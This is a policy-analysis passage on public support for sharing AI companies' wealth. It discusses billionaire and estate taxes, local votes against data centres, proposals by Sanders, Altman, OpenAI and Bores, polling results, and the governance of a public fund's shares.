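In the Carnegie Endowment's California survey, a majority of Californians said they worried that AI would worsen inequality, including through OpenAI's and Anthropic's plans to sell shares to the public. Majorities also wanted lower taxes for themselves and higher state taxes on the wealthy. Many people with those views presumably supported Proposition 40, but others could have decided that it was the wrong tax.

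### The estate tax in 2001

In 2001, George W. Bush signed a law that gradually reduced the federal tax on large estates until it disappeared in 2010, then let it return a year later. Most Americans supported the repeal, which puzzled political scientists because only the richest 1 or 2% of taxpayers had any prospect of paying the tax.

In *Homer Gets a Tax Cut* (2005), Larry Bartels examined a national survey from 2002. Three in four respondents said the gap between rich and poor had grown, and most of them thought this was bad. Yet most of those who disliked the gap favoured both Bush's tax cuts and the end of the estate tax. Their views on these policies depended strongly on whether they thought their own taxes were too high, and hardly at all on whether they thought the rich paid too little. Bartels concluded that these respondents had failed to connect inequality with tax policy. This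 is evidence for the view that the public objects to great wealth without acting on the objection, and the explanation doesn't depend on people hoping to inherit a fortune.

Lupia, Levine and colleagues (2007) challenged Bartels in *Were Bush Tax Cut Supporters "Simply Ignorant"?* He had assumed that more political knowledge would change everyone's opinion in the same direction. When they reanalysed his data without that assumption, they found that knowledge made Republicans more favourable to the tax cuts, and that over 96% of the best-informed Republicans supported them. These Republicans seem to have understood the policy and liked it.

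*Public Ignorance and Estate Tax Repeal* (2006), by Krupnikov, Levine and colleagues, makes a similar case about the estate tax. Less-informed Democrats were more likely to favour repeal, but most well-informed Democrats favoured it too, which suggests that ignorance does not fully explain the support. This is hard to reconcile with the experiment by Kuziemko and colleagues, in which support for the tax doubled among people told how few estates pay it. One possible reason for the difference is that general political knowledge does not include that fact.

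California's experience makes that experiment less encouraging for supporters of such taxes. Proposition 40 was known as the billionaire tax, so few voters can have thought they would owe it. That clarity probably helped the tax to its early lead, but it didn't protect the tax from the argument that ordinary people would pay indirectly, through lost revenue, lost businesses or later tax rises. Opponents of the billionaire tax talked about the state budget instead of the family farms that opponents of the estate tax could cite.

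### Data centres lost almost everywhere

The AI industry lost nearly every local vote on data centres on the same day that California's billionaires won. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) cites CNBC's count of 41 measures in 10 states that would restrict construction. Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) reports that the industry's only win came in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents talked about electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

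The contrast with California has several plausible causes. A data centre's neighbours can see that it might raise their water bills, whereas a billionaire's wealth has no such effect. Voters in the towns could also get what they wanted by saying no, without trusting a government to collect money and spend it well. Saying no kept things as they were in both places, which favoured the billionaires in California but meant not building in the towns.

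The threat to leave also works differently for data centres. Californians who feared losing billionaires had a reason to vote against taxing them, but people who oppose a data centre want the company to build it somewhere else.

These votes are still a poor measure of national opinion. Campaigners probably put measures on the ballot where opposition was already strong, and a town that welcomes a data centre has little reason to hold a vote. The results also don't show that people object to AI fortunes, since someone who admires Brin may not want a noisy building next door. They show that voters will act against the AI industry when the harm is local and the remedy is simple. But a town that turns a data centre away gets no share of the company's profits and no say in how it builds AI.

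## Which ways of sharing AI gains win support?

Voters who reject a data centre can only stop a project. Politicians and AI executives have also proposed ways to give the public part of the wealth that AI companies create, and one proposal would also give the public votes in the companies. Most Americans support the general idea in polls, but after hearing arguments against each policy, they prefer help with jobs and training to shares in AI companies. Owning shares might also change what people want from the AI industry.

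### How the proposals would work

In June 2026 Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, introduced a bill that would move half of the stock of large AI companies into a public wealth fund. Its official summary, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, describes a one-time tax, payable in shares, on companies with at least $200 million a year in AI-related sales. Companies with other lines of business would have to separate them from the AI part. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026), the fund would also get half of any shares a company issued later. Without that rule, a company could reduce the public's half to a quarter by doubling its number of shares.

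The fund would be worth about $7 trillion at current prices, according to *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office. It would pay out 5% of its value each year, or $350 billion, which is a little over $1,000 for each of some 340 million Americans. But payments of that size would leave none of the annual payout for health care, education and housing, which Sanders also wants the fund to support. They would also replace only a small share of lost wages. American workers earned almost $12 trillion in 2024, according to Prospect, and $350 billion is about 3% of that.

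Schena (2026) warns that such a fund would require many hard choices. One is how to raise the cash, because companies that reinvest all their money pay no dividends. If the fund sold 5% of its shares every year to pay people, its stake in each company would shrink from half to about 30% in ten years, along with its voting power.

Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed a slower transfer from many more companies. Under his American Equity Fund (Altman, 2021), every company above a certain value, in any industry, would hand over shares worth 2.5% of its market value each year. At that rate, a company's original owners would still hold half of it after 27 years, whereas Sanders's tax would take half within 90 days. Altman's fund would also collect 2.5% of the value of land from its owners, in cash, and would give every adult citizen money and shares.

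Altman estimated that each adult would receive about $13,500 a year after a decade. He started with $50 trillion in company value and $30 trillion in land, assumed that both would double, and subtracted 15% for the tax's effect on prices. A 2.5% tax on the remaining $136 trillion, divided among 250 million adults, comes to $13,600 each. More than a third of the money would come from land.

In April 2026 OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund that would invest in AI companies and in businesses that use AI, and could pay the returns directly to citizens. Gardels points out in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* that the company did not specify where the fund's first assets would come from. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls the ideas "intentionally early and exploratory".

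Altman later floated the idea of leading AI companies each giving 5% of their equity, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026). OpenAI was worth more than $850 billion (Fortune, 2026), so a 5% stake would be worth about $125 per American. If the fund paid out 5% of the stake's value each year, each person would get about $6 a year.

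Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who ran for Congress in 2026, designed his "AI dividend" as insurance. He explains in *AI Is Moving Fast* that it would start only if economic data showed that workers were in trouble, for example because many had left the labour force or productivity was rising quickly without new jobs. The money would fund direct payments, training and public oversight of AI.

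Bores would raise the money partly from a tax on tokens, the units in which companies measure AI use, and partly by reducing tax breaks for AI investment that leads to less work. The government would also take warrants, or rights to buy shares later at a fixed price. If a share costs $100 now, a warrant to buy it for $200 would be worth $300 if the share reached $500, but nothing if the share never passed $200. Bores expects AI companies to become that valuable only if they succeed in replacing human labour, which is when people would most need the money.

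Someone who hopes to gain from AI has less reason to oppose this plan than the others. A programmer who expects a higher salary can still want a payment that begins if AI ruins the job market, just as voters in Benabou and Ok's model may want insurance even when they expect their incomes to rise. Even so, Axios' *Alex Bores rolls out "AI dividend" plan to share AI wealth* (2026) reports that political groups funded by AI billionaires spent heavily to defeat Bores.

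The simplest option is to tax AI companies' profits and send people the money. Altman objects that companies can disguise profits, delay them or move them abroad. He also thinks people who own shares will want companies to grow, and that people paid from a profits tax won't have the same incentive.

| Proposal | What companies would give up | What people would get | Public votes in AI companies |
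|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders's bill | Half of their stock, once | Cash and public services | Yes, through seven commissioners |
| American Equity Fund | Shares worth 2.5% of their value each year | Cash and shares | Not specified |
| OpenAI's public wealth fund | Undecided | Possibly cash | Not specified |
| Bores's AI dividend | A tax on AI use, warrants and some tax breaks | Cash, training and oversight of AI, if AI harms workers | None unless the government uses its warrants |
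| Tax on AI profits | Part of their profits | Cash | None |

In June, Roll Call (2026) considered Sanders's bill unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress, but noted that some people in both parties and in the industry supported a public share in AI profits. Gardels reports in *The Next US Presidential Election Will Be About AI* that President Trump spoke favourably of public stakes in AI companies. Ted Cruz, a Republican senator from Texas, liked the idea of a public fund but opposed direct government ownership. He suggested that people hold index or mutual funds in individual accounts instead.

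### Majorities for sharing, and how pollsters got them

The best-known poll on Sanders's bill is part of Verasight's June 2026 survey, which asked American adults whether they supported a proposal to make AI companies transfer 50% of their stock to "a fund owned by the American public". A random half read that Sanders had proposed it, and the others read only that a senator had. These are the results from Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026):

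| | Senator not named | Sanders named |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly support | 21% | 24% |
| Somewhat support | 48% | 40% |
| Somewhat oppose | 20% | 21% |
| Strongly oppose | 12% | 15% |

Overall support was 69% without Sanders's name and 64% with it. That gap is within the margin of error, so chance could explain it. The name seems to have mattered more to Republicans, whose support fell from 59% to 48%, according to Verasight. If so, some people who like the idea would oppose it in a campaign once they knew it was Sanders's.

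Both totals probably overstate how many people have made up their minds. Most supporters chose "somewhat support", and respondents had no option to say they were unsure. When the same survey offered that option on a question about whether the government or AI companies should have the final say on safety, 35% chose it.

The wording also left out the bill's most contentious provisions, that seven commissioners would vote the shares and that existing shareholders, including pension funds, would lose half of what they owned. The poll shows that Americans like the idea of owning part of the AI industry, but it did not test whether they want the government to help run it.

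Just Capital, a nonprofit that polls Americans on how companies should behave, asked the broader question of whether everyone should receive a direct financial benefit from the wealth AI companies create. Just Capital's *65% of Americans Believe They Should Financially Benefit From AI Wealth* gives these figures:

- All respondents: 65%
- Democrats: 75%
- Republicans: 62%
- Independents: 57%
- People aged 25 to 44: 78 to 80%

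Support was about the same at every income level. If hope of getting rich made people reject sharing, better-off people and those early in their careers should have supported it less. But the question, at least as Just Capital summarizes it, described what people would get without mentioning what anyone would have to give up, so a person could say yes and still oppose any particular tax.

When Just Capital asked how to share the gains from AI, nearly every group's first choice was cash payments funded by a tax on AI profits. The youngest group preferred public ownership stakes, transfers of shares, and spending on retraining and AI safety. Young people may expect shares to gain value over the many years ahead of them, which would be an aspirational reason to support sharing AI wealth rather than oppose it.

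The toughest of these surveys made people read a very short argument against each policy, as well as one for it, before choosing to support or oppose it. The Center for Shared AI Prosperity (CSAIP), which develops policies for spreading the gains from AI, ran the survey with Blue Rose Research, a firm that tests messages for Democrats. It covered 79 economic policies and a total of 56,000 Americans.

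According to CSAIP's *What 56,000 Americans told us about AI policy* (2026), 61 of the 79 policies had more supporters than opponents after the arguments. Twelve had net support of at least +40, which means at least 70% for and at most 30% against when nobody can be undecided. Policies on jobs and training did clearly better than those on taxes, income support or ownership. People especially liked retraining and compensation for workers whose jobs AI had automated.

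Of the 48 policies that mentioned AI, 31 had majority support. If CSAIP used the same answers for this count and its count of all policies, 30 of the 31 policies that did not mention AI also had majority support. These may have done better because people already knew them. CSAIP notes that taxes on AI and shared-ownership schemes are among the least familiar ideas on its list, so support for them could still rise or fall a great deal.

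The people who ran the survey have an interest in finding that the public wants action. They warn that a popular policy may still be too weak to solve the problem it targets, which is a fair concern about retraining if AI learns new jobs faster than people do. A one-sentence objection is also a much easier test of support than the advertising that helped defeat California's billionaire tax.

Support for a policy can depend as much on who seems to pay for it as on what it offers. Dolan (2025) describes a study in which Americans broadly supported redistribution when the costs were hidden or fell on a wealthy minority, but much less when the costs were visible or widely shared. A stock transfer looks cheap by that standard because it takes shares from companies rather than money from voters. Opponents would try to change that impression by talking about retirement accounts, as supporters of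 Proposition 42 did in California.

### Higher pay or a transfer

Job policies may also win support because Americans prefer predistribution, such as a higher minimum wage, to redistribution, such as a benefit funded by taxes on the rich. Predistribution changes what people earn or own before taxes and transfers.

The strongest evidence comes from Broska, Kamphorst and Willer's 2026 *PNAS* study, *Americans favor predistributive over redistributive economic policies*. They classified the policies in 31 national surveys from 2015 to 2024, with 384,248 respondents in total, and found more support for the predistributive ones. But a predistributive policy such as a minimum wage differs in many ways from a redistributive one such as a welfare benefit, so this comparison can't show that people care about predistribution itself.

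The researchers therefore ran an experiment with 1,009 Americans in which they varied only the description of the policies. They told one group that a policy would increase the earnings of people with lower incomes, and another that it would shift resources from people with higher incomes to people with lower ones. A third group read only the basic description that everyone saw.

Support was lower in the group that read about shifting resources than in either of the other two. Describing a policy as a way to raise earnings made it no more popular than the plain description did. For anyone promoting a plan to share AI's gains, avoiding talk of taking from some and giving to others therefore seems more useful than finding a new slogan about earnings.

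Broska and colleagues also found that people liked a policy more when they thought it respected hard work and helped people who deserved it. This part of the analysis was exploratory, so the result is only suggestive, but it fits the evidence that fairness matters more than personal prospects. It also suggests that AI dividends would win less support than wage subsidies or training grants, because people would get a dividend whether or not they were working or trying to.

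A public wealth fund has features of both predistribution and redistribution. Gardels counts Sanders's fund as predistribution because the public would own shares and receive profits as an owner. But Sanders calls the transfer of shares a tax, and the fund would then send people money. The Roosevelt Institute observes that real policies often combine the two. The *PNAS* experiment described predistribution in terms of earnings, so its results apply more directly to wages than to shares. They don't show that calling a fund "shared ownership" would protect it from the unpopularity of redistribution.

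Sanders has tried to answer the objection that people do not deserve a dividend by arguing that AI companies built their products from humanity's collective knowledge. This was also the most common reason respondents gave for sharing AI gains in the Collective Intelligence Project's international survey. If voters accept the argument, they can see a dividend as a return on something they helped create rather than a gift.

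### How a stake changes its owner

None of the people in these polls owned a public share in AI yet. Their views may change once they do, just as lottery winners in Sweden and Ethiopia turned against taxes on their new wealth.

Yotam Margalit and Moses Shayo tested this with shares in *How Markets Shape Values and Political Preferences* (2021). They gave people from a national sample in England substantial sums to invest over six weeks and randomly assigned them to different versions of the task. Investing in stocks moved people to the right. Participants put more weight on merit and personal responsibility and less on equality, and their views on economic policy shifted.

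Margalit and Shayo argue that investors' politics changed because they became more familiar with markets and distrusted them less. This differs from aspirational voting because it can happen to people who don't expect to get rich. The change was also broader than the lottery winners' opposition to taxes on what they owned.

The result applies better to some AI proposals than to others. The English participants chose investments and had a reason to watch prices. Americans might do the same under Altman's 2021 plan or Cruz's individual accounts. Under Sanders's bill, commissioners would manage the shares and citizens would receive a payment. People might then learn little about markets and see the money as just another government benefit.

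Alaska's yearly dividend is the closest real example of such a payment. The state invests part of its oil revenue in the Alaska Permanent Fund, which has paid residents the dividend since 1982. The fund holds more than $89 billion and paid each resident $1,000 in 2025, according to the summary of Sanders's bill.

Alaskans have strongly defended the dividend. In a 1999 advisory vote, 83% rejected a plan to spend some of the fund's earnings on state government. In 2016, after oil revenue collapsed, Governor Bill Walker cut the payment by about half. Two years later, Mike Dunleavy won the governorship after promising to restore it in full. Popular support has preserved the dividend, but the state legislature has kept paying less than the old formula would require.

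Alaskans receive a dividend from the state's oil money, but in 2020 about 58% of voters rejected higher taxes on its largest oil fields. The vote is weak evidence that a dividend makes people protective of an industry, because many Alaskans work in oil or depend on people who do, and the companies campaigned hard against the measure. The Permanent Fund, which pays the dividend, also invests worldwide, so its value depends little on the profits of Alaskan oil producers. A fund holding only AI shares would tie people's payments to the industry much more closely.

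### A public that defends its share

Supporters of public stakes hope people will treat these stakes as Alaskans treat their dividend. Everyone would notice a missing payment, whereas a new government could repeal a tax on AI profits with few people noticing. In *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, Wilkins and Tucker (2026) think critics of government stakes in companies overlook the "civic dividends" of those stakes.

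In Meltzer and Richard's model, people given a share of the AI companies would soon want more. If the public owned half of the companies' stock, and that half were worth $7 trillion, each American's share would be about $20,600, while the average holding, including privately owned stock, would be about $41,200. Most people would own little other AI stock, so they would have only about half the average and would gain from sharing the rest. Altman seems to have foreseen this, since he wanted a constitutional amendment to limit the tax so that people could not keep "voting themselves more money".

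An equal share could therefore increase demand for redistribution, unless it also changed people's values, as investing did in England. Which effect is stronger may depend on the size of the stake. Few people would organise to protect the $6 a year they would get from a 5% stake in OpenAI, but they might well vote to protect $1,000.

### A public that accepts concentrated control

The same payment gives people a reason to oppose anything that lowers the value of AI companies. If a safety law reduced that value by 10%, each person's yearly payment under Sanders's plan would fall by about $100. Many people would gladly pay that for safer AI, but the companies could tell a family of four that the law would cost it $400 a year. That would be a direct loss, whereas California's billionaires had to persuade voters that a tax on other people would hurt them indirectly.

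The government would have the same incentive on a much larger scale. *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (Schneier on Security, 2026) shares the bill's aims but argues that public ownership would entangle the public interest with corporate profit. If Nvidia doubled in value, so would the fund's stake in it, and the fund's managers would want Nvidia to sell chips as much as any private investor would. The essay expects this to make officials more willing to remove regulations and suppress competition, and it cites Norway's large stakes in oil companies as a warning. Prospect suggests that AI companies might use a fund to fend off regulation, "maybe even as a bribe".

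Giving the public a small stake would be a cheap way for an AI company to buy support. A company that gave up 5% of its shares would keep 95% of its profits, and if those shares carried no votes, its founders would lose no control. Each member of the public would receive a few dollars, and politicians who had announced a partnership with the industry might find it awkward to restrain it.

However, people who own part of a company may still distrust those who run it. Shareholders sue companies and vote against their directors. Citizens who received an AI dividend might follow the industry more closely and demand more influence over it. Margalit and Shayo measured views on economic values and policy, not on who should run powerful companies, and Alaska's dividend doesn't come from companies that Alaskans want to restrain. So there is no direct evidence yet on whether a stake in AI would make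 people more willing to leave its founders in charge.

### Who casts the votes

The proposals differ most on whether the public's shares would carry votes as well as a claim on profits. Sanders wants both. The commissioners of his proposed fund would use its votes to block decisions that hurt Americans, and would have to promote workers' welfare, public safety, competition, the environment and the fund's solvency. These goals can conflict, since the safest decision may be bad for the fund.

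The fund's number of votes would depend on details that few poll respondents would be likely to consider. The bill would take equity "in exact proportion" to what is outstanding, which seems to mean half of every kind of share. At Anthropic, the founders' single special share carries 50.1% of the vote. If the fund received half of the other shares but no part of that one, it would have about 25% of the vote, and the founders could still outvote it.

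If the fund did get half of the votes at every large AI company in the country, its seven commissioners would have enormous influence over those companies. The president would nominate them from a list supplied by Congress, the Senate would confirm them, and no more than four could belong to one party. They would be more accountable than founders, because voters elect the politicians who choose them. But control would still be concentrated, and few Americans trust the federal government to make decisions about AI.

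Other countries have tried to keep politicians from controlling public investment funds. The Hoover Institution describes a Canadian fund whose board, rather than elected officials, appoints the managers and sets investment policy. Norway's $2 trillion fund is widely admired, yet its parliament still argues about which companies to exclude and how the fund should use its rights as a shareholder. The more a government insulates a fund from politics, the less say voters have in how the fund votes its shares. This may be acceptable for a fund that owns a small part of thousands of companies, but it would defeat Sanders's purpose of giving the public more say over AI.

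Gardels would put shares in individual and family accounts to avoid government control. This would spread ownership widely and might appeal to people who want a share of AI's profits but distrust officials. But millions of small shareholders rarely vote together, and at Anthropic the founders could outvote them even if they did.
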